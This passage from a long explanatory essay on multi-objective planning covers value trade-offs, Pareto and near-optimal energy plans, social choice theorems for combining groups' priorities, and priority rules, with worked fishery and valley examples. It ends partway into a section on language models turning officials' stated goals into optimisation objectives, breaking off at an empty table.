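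Some people refuse to make the trade-off. Psychologists call a value that a person won't exchange for money or other goods a protected value. The refusal may not depend on quantity, so the person may think destroying one sacred site is as wrong as destroying ten. Elicitation methods can't represent this refusal. Finlayson and Neilson removed one person who wouldn't weight several of the goals, because their statistical method couldn't handle the missing weights. Excluding such people is normal practice, but it makes a community look more willing to trade than it is.

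Gregory replies that people who refuse are sometimes objecting to the process. At Tillamook Bay in Oregon, many residents at first refused to discuss trade-offs in cleaning up the estuary. The researchers gave them a workbook that set out the pros and cons of each plan and let them vote, say what they would pay and explain why. Most then agreed to take part, and several said they had held back because they thought the process would ignore their concerns.

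He also describes a project to choose a site for hazardous waste in Washington state, where an Indian Nation agreed to let distance from known sacred sites stand in for part of its cultural identity. Nobody thought the measure was complete, but everyone involved preferred it to leaving culture out. The Nation's agreement matters because the same measure would have been an insult if an analyst had imposed it. Even with consent, a site closer to the sacred sites could still score better in a weighted sum if the saving were large enough. If the people concerned would never accept that trade, the analyst can make the distance a constraint. Other people will bear the consequences of the constraint, so a public body still has to decide whether to accept it.

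No method can question people who haven't been born. Mavrommati, Borsuk and Howarth (2017) say that conventional economic methods struggle to assess nature's value to future generations, and propose deliberation between citizens and scientists instead. *Policy support tool*, from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, says that such discussion encourages people to look beyond their own interests. A participant can speak for future residents, or ask, as in one of Gregory's examples, whether 50 years is long enough to consider, but the resulting weight will still be a living person's guess. The Alouette committee's monitoring studies and standing council offered a partial remedy, because people who come to the river later can use them to argue for a different flow.

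## Can a tool present choices without fixing the weights?

People often can't say how much profit they would give up for a square kilometre of habitat until they see which plans are possible. An analyst can therefore compute the plans before anyone weighs the trade-offs, as researchers did with the 2,419 maps of the Lossa basin. This spares people from putting numbers on imaginary trade-offs, but it gives the analyst a lot of control over which possible trade-offs they see.

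### Showing the whole trade-off

The most direct approach is to compute the Pareto-optimal plans, or a good sample of them, and let people look through them. A conventional optimiser can find them by repeating the constraint method. In the bay, it would maximise profit with at least 20 km² of habitat, then with at least 30, and so on up to 80. This produces plans A, B, D and C, which the authority can compare before anyone sets a weight.

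*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes a lake where such a comparison would help. Farmers downstream want the operator to store water through the winter and spring for irrigation, but a fuller lake is more likely to flood people on the shore. Hydropower and navigation complicate the choice. The operator and the people affected need to see how much favoring one use would harm the others.

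The number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. Trying ten minimum levels for every objective but one takes 10 runs with two objectives and 10,000 with five. Evolutionary search can look for the whole set of options at once, though it may miss some. Modellers can also reduce the number of runs by first merging similar objectives into one score.

In *Battling Arrow's Paradox to Discover Robust Water Management Alternatives*, Kasprzyk, Reed and Hadka (2015) warn that merging objectives lets some of them determine the plan in ways nobody can predict. They studied urban water supply in the Lower Rio Grande Valley in Texas and found that formulating the problem with fewer, merged objectives could bias the decision. They link this to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for combining several rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The link is loose,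 because a weighted sum uses the size of differences as well as their order, but the grouped objectives on the Great Barrier Reef showed that the practical problem is real. Kasprzyk and colleagues also found that a modern evolutionary program can search more effectively with more objectives, contrary to what modellers usually assume.

### Stating the problem in several ways

Even a complete set of Pareto-optimal plans can mislead people if the indicators are badly chosen. In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) studied the Red River in Vietnam, where four large reservoirs generate hydropower, supply water to farms and protect Hanoi from floods. They wrote four versions of the problem, with different objectives, constraints and measures of risk. They used evolutionary search to find rules for releasing water under each version, then scored those rules on the other versions'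 objectives.

On the Red River, reservoir rules designed to minimise expected flood damage, the average over many simulated years, increased the risk of a catastrophic flood in Hanoi. Suppose one rule causes £10m of damage every year, while another causes none in 99 years out of 100 and £900m in the remaining year. The optimiser selects the second rule because its average is lower, at £9m a year. The extra risk to Hanoi came with more hydropower, since reservoirs must be fairly full to generate power but fairly empty to catch a flood.

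A planner who used only that version would have seen an orderly trade-off between electricity and flood damage, with no sign of the danger. Planning for the worst case did not solve the problem either. Quinn and colleagues found worst-case measures too unstable to represent the trade-offs well.

Comparing versions of a problem is most useful when people disagree about what the problem is. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* then recommends an iterative process in which people learn from alternative versions and from one another. But somebody has to write the versions. All four Red River versions dealt with hydropower, farm water and flooding in Hanoi, so comparing them could not reveal a concern they all omitted, such as what happens to people who live beside the reservoirs.

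### Accepting any plan that is good enough

Some people find it easier to say what they couldn't accept than what they would trade. Suppose the authority in the bay requires at least £50m of profit and 40 km² of habitat. Plans A and C fail, while B and D pass. The analyst can then test the plans in many simulated futures and count how often each one meets both minimums, rather than look for the highest score. If profits fell by 30%, B would still earn £56m but D would earn only £42m, so B is the safer choice.

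Reed and Herman (2016) apply this idea to urban water supply in *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*. They set three requirements: reliability above 99%, restrictions on water use below 20%, and worst-case costs below 5%. Of the robustness measures they compared, only the one based on minimum levels led to a plan that met all three. This is not very surprising, since that measure rewards plans for meeting requirements, but it shows that a plan can look robust by another measure and still fail to give customers what they asked for.

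The minimums are value judgements too. Raising the profit requirement from £50m to £70m would eliminate D. If the fishing crews insisted on £70m and the birdwatchers on 60 km², no plan would pass, and the method has no rule for deciding who should give way.

### Plans that cost a little more

Energy modellers usually start from the cheapest plan and look for different ones that cost only slightly more. These near-optimal alternatives are useful because a least-cost model leaves out so much of what people care about. Esser (2024), in *Modelling to generate alternatives for decarbonizing the energy supply*, sets out the procedure in four steps:

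1. Find the cheapest plan and its cost, *C*.
2. Choose a margin, *ε*, such as 5%.
3. Make cost a constraint, so that no plan may cost more than (1 + *ε*) × *C*.
4. Replace cost with a new objective that looks for different plans, and solve the problem repeatedly.

In the last step, the solver minimises *v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂ + …, where each *x* is the amount of one technology. A positive *v* pushes that technology out of the plan and a negative one brings it in. Modellers also call the *v* values weights, but these weights direct the search and don't express anyone's priorities. Modellers can set them to penalise whatever appeared in earlier plans, or to push each technology in turn to its highest and lowest possible level.

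Suppose the town beside the bay needs 100 GWh of heat a year. Heat pumps supply it for £50 per MWh, geothermal wells for £52 and wood-pellet boilers for £60. With a margin of 5% over the cheapest option, the town can spend up to £5.25m a year.

| Instruction to the solver | Heat pumps | Geothermal | Wood pellets | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise cost | 100 GWh | 0 | 0 | £5.00m |
| Use as much geothermal heat as possible | 0 | 100 GWh | 0 | £5.20m |
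| Use as much wood as possible | 75 GWh | 0 | 25 GWh | £5.25m |

A least-cost model would show the town only the first row. Residents who dislike the noise of heat pumps might be happy to pay another £200,000 a year together for the option in the second. But with a margin of 1%, geothermal wells could supply at most 25 GWh and wood at most 5 GWh, so the town would seem to have little choice.

Near-optimal plans can also help people who already have a Pareto-optimal set. The authority in the bay discarded a plan with £70m of profit and 40 km² of habitat. If that plan would have employed far more deckhands, discarding it was a mistake that the authority could not have seen from the profit and habitat figures. Finke, Kachirayil and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling to generate near-Pareto-optimal alternatives (MGPA)*, combine the two methods by looking for different plans close to the Pareto-optimal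 ones. The combined method is more complex, and they have not yet connected it to real decision-makers.

### Eleven stakeholders and 691 energy plans

Few studies have tried near-optimal planning with the people who would live with the result. The fullest is by Bergup and colleagues, whose interviews about the Ruhr University Bochum campus came up earlier. The university uses about as much energy as 12,000 German households and aims to eliminate its greenhouse gas emissions by 2045.

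The researchers first interviewed 16 people about what mattered to them. The interviewees included managers, students, staff, energy experts, and representatives of utility companies, the state agency that owns the buildings and a local climate initiative. The researchers used their answers to draw up 11 objectives under five headings: costs and staffing, the environment, security of supply, ease of implementation, and life on campus. The last heading covered the space equipment would take up and the number of lorries delivering fuel.

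The researchers then used these objectives to guide a conventional optimiser. For most objectives, they chose one group of technologies that raised the indicator and another that kept it low. The optimiser searched for plans that used as much or as little of each group as possible, with cost margins of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. It also searched technology by technology, as modellers normally do. Including the cheapest plan, there were 691 alternatives, some of them identical.

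Steering the search by people's objectives widened the range of results for four of these objectives: investment cost, staffing, technical difficulty and space on campus. Some of the extra variety was worthless, because at margins above 5% the solver sometimes satisfied the search instructions by adding equipment that was never used. The researchers excluded those plans when they compared the ranges for investment cost and staffing.

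Twelve of the 16 people returned for a second interview. Two of them answered jointly, which is why the study counts 11 stakeholders. The utility companies did not take part in this round. The researchers obtained weights by swing weighting and also asked whether a very good result on one objective could make up for a poor result on another. Most people largely rejected the kind of compensation that a weighted sum allows. The researchers therefore used a different value function:

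*V* = (*w*₁*s*₁^γ + *w*₂*s*₂^γ + …)^(1/γ)

Here *s* is a plan's score on an objective, from 0 to 1. When γ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. The researchers set γ to 0.2, which penalises uneven scores. With two equally weighted objectives, a plan that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other gets 0.5 from a weighted sum but only 0.34 from this formula. A plan that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5 from either formula.

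Bergup and colleagues then used each person's answers to rank all 691 plans. The cheapest plan ranked between about 50th and 200th for everyone, and only three people had it in their top 10%. The researchers conclude that stakeholders seem to accept higher costs in return for other benefits. But the cheapest plan ranked above about 70% of the alternatives for everyone, and the students and staff interviewed would probably not have to pay the difference themselves.

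No plan was in everybody's top 10%, but all the highly ranked plans had some features in common. They ran a deep geothermal plant and recovered waste heat from the university's data centre, both at full capacity, and they used heat pumps for at least 56% of the cooling. For about eight people, every top plan also included groundwater heat pumps, pellet boilers and a plant that makes heat and power from biological waste.

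The main disagreement was over whether electricity or biomass should supply the rest of the heat. One person, who gave a high weight to investment cost, got plans with far more biomethane heating than anyone else's. Two others worried about swings in energy prices, and hardly any of their top plans used high-temperature heat pumps. People with similar rankings did not necessarily come from the same part of the university.

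One of the two people worried about prices declined to weight the environmental objectives, saying that long experience in the field made it hard to give general answers about the chosen indicators. The study later describes this person as giving the environment a relatively low weight, which is different from declining to answer. Anyone who read only the rankings would mistake this person's objection to the question for indifference to the environment.

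Bergup and colleagues list several limits. Groups of technologies only approximate an objective, and the rules for forming them may need changing elsewhere. Within a group, the optimiser tends to vary whatever is cheapest to vary, even if it matters less to the objective. The diversity of energy sources depends on the whole plan, so it could not steer the search. Methods for ranking plans were designed for short lists, not hundreds of alternatives. The omission of technical reliability, mentioned earlier, is more serious. The researchers suggest a joint workshop next and don't report that the university has chosen a plan.

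### What happened in the other studies?

Esser and colleagues' earlier study of the same campus (2025) involved stakeholders in the modelling itself. *Modelling to generate alternatives for the energy transition* (Finke, Esser and colleagues, 2025) reports that the stakeholders helped to define the problem and check the model. After seeing the cheapest plan, they discussed how far above its cost to go and which technologies to vary. Even at 1% above the lowest cost, they had a wide choice of heating systems. The researchers displayed five plans, some of which spread the risk over many technologies, while others would be simpler to build and maintain.

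The participants still found the full set of alternatives hard to interpret. Bergup and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that study, also judge that stakeholders' interests did not guide the search for different plans. The later study addressed both problems by asking for objectives at the start and weights at the end, so it relied on weights again to make hundreds of plans manageable.

Also in 2025, Vågerö and colleagues gave stakeholders an interactive tool for exploring near-optimal energy plans. According to Bergup and colleagues, Vågerö's team chose the performance measures and inferred preferences mainly from the technologies stakeholders selected. Someone might pick a plan with few wind turbines because of the view, the birds or the price of electricity, and the selection alone doesn't show which.

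In the method from Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, people pick favourites from a first set of plans without explaining why. The program looks for features that set those favourites apart, such as an unusual amount of offshore wind, then searches for more plans with the same features. Lombardi and Pfenninger tested the method on a model of Portugal with a margin of 10%, using five invented preferences instead of real participants. They based these preferences, which included low energy imports and little use of hydrogen, partly on earlier interviews in the country.

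The first search produced 260 plans, and about 1% of them came close to the best compromise between the five preferences. The second produced 270, and about 18% came close. One of the new compromises spread wind farms across regions much more evenly than any comparable plan in the first set. The method did not help with the preference for building less infrastructure, because pushing technologies to extremes tends to add equipment. To measure compromise, the researchers had to combine the five preferences in a weighted sum, and they gave each the same weight.

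### Is the menu neutral?

The Portuguese test gives the clearest evidence that the plans a tool presents depend on who designs the search. Both sets of plans were for the same country, with the same technologies and cost limit. A group looking at the first set could easily have concluded that compromise was almost impossible, when the program had mostly searched elsewhere. Large models have too many near-optimal plans for anyone to compute them all, so modellers must decide what kind of variety to look for. Lombardi and Pfenninger think modellers shouldn't make that decision alone.

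The cost margin is another value judgement. In the town beside the bay, a 5% margin lets residents together spend up to £250,000 a year on quiet, clean air and everything else the model doesn't price. The Bochum researchers took their upper limit of 30% from earlier research on what people generally accept. Under that limit, a plan that costs 31% more than the cheapest is excluded whatever its other merits, so cost still has a special status even when nobody gives it a weight.

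Water planners have had a similar argument about "scenario-neutral" analysis, which varies factors such as rainfall and population growth to see which matter most, without relying on particular forecasts. According to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, Quinn and colleagues have questioned whether this analysis is neutral, because analysts still assume how far each factor can vary and whether the factors move together.

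Someone also has to shorten the list. If an analyst shows the town only the three plans in the table, residents will argue about heat pumps, geothermal wells and wood. An equal split between heat pumps and geothermal wells would cost £5.1m and might suit more people than any of the three, but the solver didn't search for it because it isn't extreme enough.

A menu of plans is still more useful than a single plan from a least-cost model, which hides the same judgements and gives people nothing to compare it with. In Bochum, the alternatives showed that the university could probably agree on the geothermal plant and spend its meetings on electricity and biomass, where people disagreed. People can also ask for a plan that isn't on the menu, if someone is willing to run the model again.

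Choosing from the menu still means making a trade-off. Finke and colleagues show that a near-optimal plan becomes the cheapest when suitable costs or subsidies are added to the model. In the town, a subsidy of just over £2 per MWh would make geothermal heat the cheapest option, so residents who choose it are treating its advantages as worth at least that much. Where private companies build the power stations, they won't build a more expensive plant just because the public prefers it, so the government may have to pay such a subsidy or penalise the alternatives.

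In the Bochum process, the modellers present the alternatives before anyone decides, and the university is run centrally enough for a few people to make the decision. For a national plan, a minister is more likely to choose, as with the six pathways for Great Britain. If the authority in the bay chooses D over B, it values each extra square kilometre of habitat at £2m or more. Unless somebody publishes that figure, the crews will know that they lost but not what value the authority placed on the habitat.

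## How should the priorities of disagreeing groups be combined?

Suppose the authority in charge of the bay asks two groups how much profit it should give up for another square kilometre of protected habitat. The fishing crews say £0.3m and the birdwatchers say £3m. An optimiser would choose plan A using the crews' price and plan C using the birdwatchers' price. The authority therefore needs a combination rule, which turns several groups' priorities into one decision.

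### Averaging the weights

An average seems the obvious rule, but the authority can average the same two answers in different ways.

| What the authority averages | Combined price of 1 km² | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds per square kilometre | £1.65m | C |
| Square kilometres per pound | £0.55m | A |
| Either one, using the geometric mean | £0.95m | B |

For the middle row, the analyst takes the reciprocal of each answer. The crews think £1m of profit is worth 3.33 km² of habitat, and the birdwatchers think it is worth 0.33 km². The average is 1.83 km² for £1m, or £0.55m per km². Large numbers dominate an ordinary average, so the result favours the birdwatchers if the analyst writes the ratio as pounds per km² and the crews if the analyst writes it as km² per pound.

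The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, gives the same price either way, about three times the crews' price and a third of the birdwatchers'. This consistency makes it a better default for exchange rates, but it works badly with extreme answers. If one group says habitat is worth nothing, the combined price is zero, however much everyone else values it. A group that refuses to trade habitat for money has no price to include.

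An analyst might instead make each group's weights add up to 1 and then average them. The result then depends on the ranges used for scaling. With the three pairs of ranges used for the bay earlier, the combined price is £0.96m, £0.80m or £1.28m, although neither group's priorities have changed. B wins at all three prices, but C would win at £1.33m. Munda asks whether average weights mean anything.

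### Combining opinions of whole plans

The authority can also leave each group's weights unchanged and combine the groups' scores for complete plans. Suppose a valley upstream of the bay has three possible plans for its land and water. An analyst scores the plans using each group's weights, then rescales the scores so that every group's favourite gets 1, much as the reef fishery researchers did.

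| Group | Share of residents | Plan P | Plan Q | Plan R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishers | 30% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Farmers | 25% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Townspeople | 45% | 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Each of the three plans wins under at least one familiar rule.

| Combination rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with groups counting equally | **0.733** | 0.717 | 0.5 |
| Average, weighted by population | 0.66 | **0.678** | 0.585 |
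| Best worst case (lowest group score) | 0.3 | **0.55** | 0.2 |
| Share of first choices | 30% | 25% | **45%** |

Q wins under pairwise majority voting, beating P by 70% to 30% and R by 55% to 45%. R has the most first choices because the fishers and farmers split their votes, but it would lose a two-way vote against either P or Q because both groups dislike it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes this as a weakness of counting first choices, though the method may be reasonable when people have stated only their favourites.

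Both averages depend on setting every group's favourite plan to 1, which assumes that every group benefits equally from getting its favourite. Suppose the townspeople have twice as much at stake as the other groups, because they could lose their homes and the others only some income. Doubling the townspeople's scores raises the equal-group average to 0.9 for Q and 0.83 for P, so Q overtakes P. If the analyst leaves their scores undoubled but sets each group's least favourite plan to 0 as well as its favourite to 1, P and Q tie. This kind of scaling is also open to a fairness objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it treats a person who is happy with cheap food as no better or worse off than one who gets the caviar they insist on.

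As on the reef, the equal-group average also depends on how the analyst groups the valley's residents, even when the residents and their opinions stay the same. If the analyst splits the townspeople into shopkeepers and commuters with identical opinions, Q wins with 0.675, against 0.625 for both P and R. With three such groups, R wins with 0.7.

That kind of split doesn't change the result under population weights or the best worst case, but the best worst case can let a very small group decide the outcome. Twenty oyster growers among the fishers might score P at 1.0 and Q at 0.1. Listing them separately would cut Q's worst score to 0.1, and P would win with a worst score of 0.3. Population weights avoid giving so few people that much influence, but somebody has to decide which population to count. Counting only residents of the valley would leave out people who live downstream or visit the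 river on Sundays.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a cleverer voting rule would not remove all these difficulties. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and produce one overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions, which apply to groups as follows:

1. The rule works whatever rankings the groups submit.
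2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If every group prefers one plan to another, the overall ranking does too.
4. No group is a dictator, whose preference between any two plans always prevails.
5. The overall order of two plans depends only on how the groups rank those two.

When there are more than two plans, no rule meets all five conditions.

Majority voting can produce a cycle. Suppose the farmers preferred R to P and the townspeople preferred P to Q, but both groups kept their favourites. P would beat Q by 75% to 25%, Q would beat R by 55% to 45%, and R would beat P by 70% to 30%. Whichever plan the authority adopted, a majority would prefer another. An official who arranged the votes in rounds could make any of the three plans win by introducing it in the last round.

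The valley's original preferences cause no cycle because they are "single-peaked", meaning that when the plans are placed in the order P, Q, R, each group likes them less the further they are from its favourite. The same is true of plans A, B and C in the bay for anyone who values habitat at a fixed price. Majority voting therefore suits questions with one main dimension, such as how much seabed to close, but is less dependable for plans that differ in jobs, scenery, cost and wildlife. Discussion can help, since researchers have found that it sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked.

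Arrow's result can also apply to objectives instead of groups, if a tool uses only the order of the plans on each objective. The philosopher Susan Hurley, who wrote about conflicting moral values, objected that the first condition makes little sense for objectives, because a fixed standard allows only one ranking of the same plans, while a group might have ranked them differently.

### What more information makes possible

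The rules covered by Arrow's theorem use only rankings, so they can't distinguish a fisher who would lose a livelihood under R from one who would merely miss a view. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Sen (1999) explains that taking account of how strongly each person holds their preferences does not escape the theorem, but comparing how well off different people are does. Choosing the option with the best worst case requires only a judgement about who is worse off than whom, while choosing the option with the highest total benefit requires comparing the size of one group's gains with another's losses.

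Sen adds that rough comparisons often suffice. We can judge that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost without an exact scale of happiness. In the valley, people might agree only that the townspeople have between half and twice as much at stake as each of the other groups. With each group counted once, P has the highest total if the townspeople's stake is less than 1.2 times that of the others, and Q has the highest total if it is between 1.2 and 2 times. R would have the highest total only above 2.4 times, which is outside the agreed range, so the authority can discard R without settling the exact figure.

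This is a reason for a planning tool to collect both weights and evidence about what each group stands to lose, such as income, food or a home. Sen also notes that votes leave out people who don't take part, while a judgement about social welfare should include them.

Grading plans instead of ranking them is another way to avoid Arrow's theorem. People can mark each plan "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", and the plan with the highest median grade wins. Grades contain more information than rankings, which don't show whether someone's second choice is good or terrible. But the method works only if people mean roughly the same thing by each word. If the fishers call a small loss "terrible" and the farmers call the same loss "acceptable", the grades may be no more informative than rankings.

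### Harsanyi's argument for a sum

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that the only consistent choice is a weighted sum of people's utilities. His conclusion follows from assumptions about how prospects with uncertain outcomes are ranked. He assumed that each person ranks them by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. He also assumed that the public decision-maker does the same, and agrees with the people whenever they all agree.

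Choosing the plan with the best worst case breaks these assumptions, as a coin toss shows. Suppose one plan scores 1 for the crews and 0 for the birdwatchers, another scores 0 and 1, and a compromise scores 0.4 for each. Tossing a coin between the first two plans gives each group 0.5 on average, so both groups prefer the toss to the compromise. An authority using the best worst case values each of the first two plans at 0, its lowest score, so the expected value of the toss is also 0. The authority therefore picks the compromise, though both groups prefer the toss. If it adds up the scores instead, the toss is worth 1 and the compromise 0.8, so it picks the toss.

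However, the coin toss has no higher a sum than giving the crews everything, though many people would call the toss fairer because it gives the birdwatchers a chance. A sum also does not depend on how unequally the total is shared.

Sen and the economist John Weymark have a more technical objection. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, and a deckhand who turns down a gamble may be cautious rather than needy, so these utilities might be a poor measure of how much good a plan does. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls the resulting rules "weighted utilitarian". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi and disputes that wellbeing has a precise scale independent of these utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) also support him. They assume that the sum of people's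 utilities correctly ranks outcomes without risk, then show that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of that sum. Mongin and Pivato (2018) separate this technical dispute from the ethical objections to utilitarianism.

Unanimous agreement can mislead the authority too. Two people may agree to a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Similarly, the crews might support a closure because they expect it to increase their catch, and the birdwatchers because they expect the crews to give up fishing. At least one group is wrong, so their agreement is a weak reason to adopt the plan.

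Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up groups' scores when a plan's effects are uncertain, but it doesn't determine the weights. Counting groups equally and counting residents equally are both consistent with it but lead to different plans for the valley. The theorem is also about adding scores across people, so it doesn't justify adding profit and habitat together.

### Multiplying the gains

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950 for two parties bargaining over a deal. For each option, the analyst works out how much each party would gain compared with no deal and multiplies the gains, then picks the option with the largest product. If having no plan is worth 0 to every group in the valley, the product is 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for P, 0.33 for Q and 0.06 for R, so the analyst picks Q.

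Doubling the townspeople's scores would double all three products and leave Q first, so the analyst doesn't have to compare one group's gains with another's. Nash's rule avoids Arrow's result because its ranking of any two plans also depends on what happens if the groups fail to agree. The rule also gives a badly treated group some protection, since one very small gain makes the product small.

But the rule favors groups that would do well without an agreement. Suppose the townspeople would still get 0.53 if the valley adopted no plan, while the fishers and farmers would get nothing. The townspeople would reject P, which gives them 0.3. They would gain 0.02 from Q and 0.47 from R, so Q's product would be 0.012 and R's 0.028. R would win, although it is the worst plan for the other two groups. An analyst who uses the Nash product therefore has to state what each group would get without an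 agreement, and whether that starting point is fair.

### When people misreport their priorities

All these results assume honest answers. When groups count equally, P has the highest average score and is worth 0.3 to the townspeople. If they falsely score P at 0, its average falls to 0.633 and Q wins, which is worth 0.55 to them. The fishers could respond by scoring Q at 0, and P would win again.

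Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that voting rules have this problem in general. If a rule accepts all possible rankings, always picks a single winner and allows at least three different plans to win, then either one voter dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. Their theorem concerns rankings, but the valley example shows that scores also give people opportunities to exaggerate.

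Some tactical voting is harmless. If the authority counts first choices, R wins with 45%. But the fishers prefer Q to R, and if they voted for Q instead of P, Q would win with 55%. Their tactic would help a compromise that most residents prefer to R.

To manipulate the result successfully, a group usually has to know what others want and work out which false answer would help it most. An interactive planning tool could make both easier by showing everyone's weights and letting each group rerun the model. But removing those features would also make it harder for people to challenge an unfair plan. The authority could instead collect everyone's weights privately before it publishes any of them.

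It could also use the median, the middle answer. Suppose hotel owners join the crews and birdwatchers as a third group and value a square kilometre at £0.9m. The median is then £0.9m, which selects B. If the birdwatchers claim £30m instead of £3m, the median stays the same, while the geometric mean rises from £0.93m to £2m and the choice moves from B to C. The median resists exaggeration here because preferences over A, B and C are single-peaked. However, it also gives no extra weight to strong feelings that are genuine.

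### Rights that no total can outweigh

Some people reject the search for a better formula because they think certain claims should not be added into a total at all. For example, if an Indigenous community has a right to fish in part of the valley, the authority can treat that right as a constraint that every plan must respect. But somebody has to decide which claims are rights, and there may be no plan that respects two conflicting rights.

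Respecting rights can also mean adopting a plan that everyone likes less than another. Sen proved in 1970 that even minimal rights over personal matters can conflict with unanimous preferences. His example involved two people and a controversial book, but the same problem can arise in siting a wind turbine. Suppose there is money for one turbine, and each of two villages has the right to decide whether to accept it.

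| Village | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westham | Turbine in Eastham | Turbine in Westham | No turbine |
| Eastham | No turbine | Turbine in Eastham | Turbine in Westham |

Eastham refuses the turbine, and Westham accepts it rather than have none, so it goes to Westham. Yet both villages would rather have it in Eastham than in Westham. A tool that removes every plan that all groups consider worse than another would therefore remove the outcome their rights lead to. The villages might avoid that outcome by signing a contract to build in Eastham. Some philosophers object that Sen's condition represents rights poorly.

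### Ranking people or giving them shares

A fair procedure can matter as much as the result. Stagl argues that when developers value land by its price and birdwatchers value it by its species, no single measure can settle which option is best, so public bodies should also judge how they reach decisions. In the valley, the authority could use a simple lottery, drawing a resident at random and adopting that person's favourite plan. Nobody would have a reason to lie about their favourite, and each group's chance of getting its plan would match its share of residents. But the lottery would have a 45% chance of choosing plan R, which most residents consider the worst. Lotteries are easier to accept for decisions that recur, such as who fishes the best ground each season, because the losers get another chance.

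Public services often use priority rules instead. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two basic types. With strict ranking, an agency serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next. If supplies run out partway through a category, everyone in that category has an equal chance of being served. With weighted shares, each category gets a fixed proportion of the supply.

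The choice between strict ranking and fixed shares matters most when there is little to share. Suppose the bay's quota is 1,000 tonnes, and the authority wants 200 tonnes to go to families who fish for food. It could rank the families first, giving them the first 200 tonnes, or give them a fixed 20% share. The commercial boats would get 800 tonnes either way. If the quota falls to 300 tonnes, strict ranking still gives the families 200 and leaves the boats 100, while fixed shares give the families 60 and the boats 240.

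Moon and Guha use data on people in one North American city's homeless shelters to compare two rules for allocating housing. The strict rule houses families before single adults, and the weighted rule gives families 70% of the places. They then compare the results for refugee claimants and everyone else, although neither rule mentions refugee status. With enough housing for 5% of the shelter population, the strict rule would house 5.5% of the refugee claimants and 4.4% of the others. An official would see a gap of about one percentage point, but for people waiting for a home, it means refugee claimants have a 26% better chance. The weighted rule cuts that advantage to 13%.

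Scarcity can make such relative gaps very large. If one group has a 40% chance of getting help and another has 1%, the first is 40 times as likely to get it. Adding one percentage point to both chances leaves the difference at 39 points but roughly halves the ratio. Moon and Guha conclude that strict ranking can cause extreme relative disparities when supplies are very short, while weighted shares keep the ratio fairly steady until one category has all it needs.

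Their calculations don't show that shares are better, because they chose the 70% figure arbitrarily, modelled a single round of housing and did not measure how much each person would benefit. If the families in the bay would go hungry without their catch, putting them first may justify a large disparity. Moon and Guha acknowledge that lotteries may be fairer as a procedure but can be hard to defend when some people's needs are far more urgent. Their comparison does show that an agency should test a priority rule on a bad year as well as a normal one, and check its effects on groups the rule doesn't name.

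### Bargaining, and Munda's alternative

Groups can also negotiate a plan themselves. Unlike a formula that chooses from a fixed list, negotiators can change the plans, for instance by paying crews to accept a closure. But they may protect whoever benefits from the present arrangement. Munda studied a water dispute in Troina, a Sicilian town of 10,000 people. When his team scored the options on several criteria, continuing as before ranked near the bottom. That option was poor for some groups but middling or good for the rest, including almost all the powerful ones. Munda describes the result as an impasse, not a real equilibrium.

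Munda's social multi-criteria evaluation is meant to include people's views without letting the strongest participants set the weights. Analysts study the institutions involved, interview people and run surveys to find out which groups a decision affects and what those groups want. They then rank the options on the chosen criteria and separately analyse which groups support or oppose each option. *SOCRATES Manual* (Munda, Azzini and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that the European Commission's research centre has published for the method.

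The method doesn't take weights from participants. Munda's reasons are partly technical, since different ways of eliciting and averaging weights give different answers, and partly ethical. In the Pyrenees ski dispute, some local people wouldn't say publicly what they thought because they feared being shunned or losing their jobs, in one case with a hotel owner who strongly supported the new ski facilities. The researchers therefore added private interviews and anonymous questionnaires. Munda also argues that a community's absence from a meeting doesn't justify ignoring what a project would do to it.

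Munda would instead derive weights from a few clearly stated ethical positions and show how the ranking changes between them. Because these weights express importance, he doesn't use them in a weighted sum. In the valley, a report using this approach might explain that P is best if every group counts equally, and that Q is best if every resident counts equally or if the worst-off group comes first. Officials would still have to choose between those positions, and Munda insists that they remain responsible for that choice even when the public participates.

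In practice, the research team also has considerable influence over which ethical positions to include. Munda admits that subjective judgement is unavoidable. When his team turned the interviews about the ski resort into criteria, its members discussed at length how to limit the bias of colleagues with strong environmental convictions.

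## What changes when a language model writes the objective?

An official with a language model can skip the long discussions that Munda's team held over its criteria. The official types a goal, and the language model turns it into a problem for a conventional solver, including any weights. This can take minutes and lets people who can't program use an optimiser. But people rarely state exchange rates between goals in ordinary sentences, so the language model has to supply them. An official who looks only at the finished plan won't know what they are.

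### One sentence, three fisheries

Suppose an official types "protect jobs but put stocks first" for the bay's fishery. In the textbook model from earlier, the stock would weigh 10,000 tonnes if nobody fished it, and each extra 1,000 tonnes left in the sea means 200 fewer days' work a year for the crews. A language model could plausibly write any of these versions of the objective, each with a constraint that the fleet must not make a loss.

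| Version | What the solver maximises | Stock in the sea | Days at sea per year |
|---|---|---|---|
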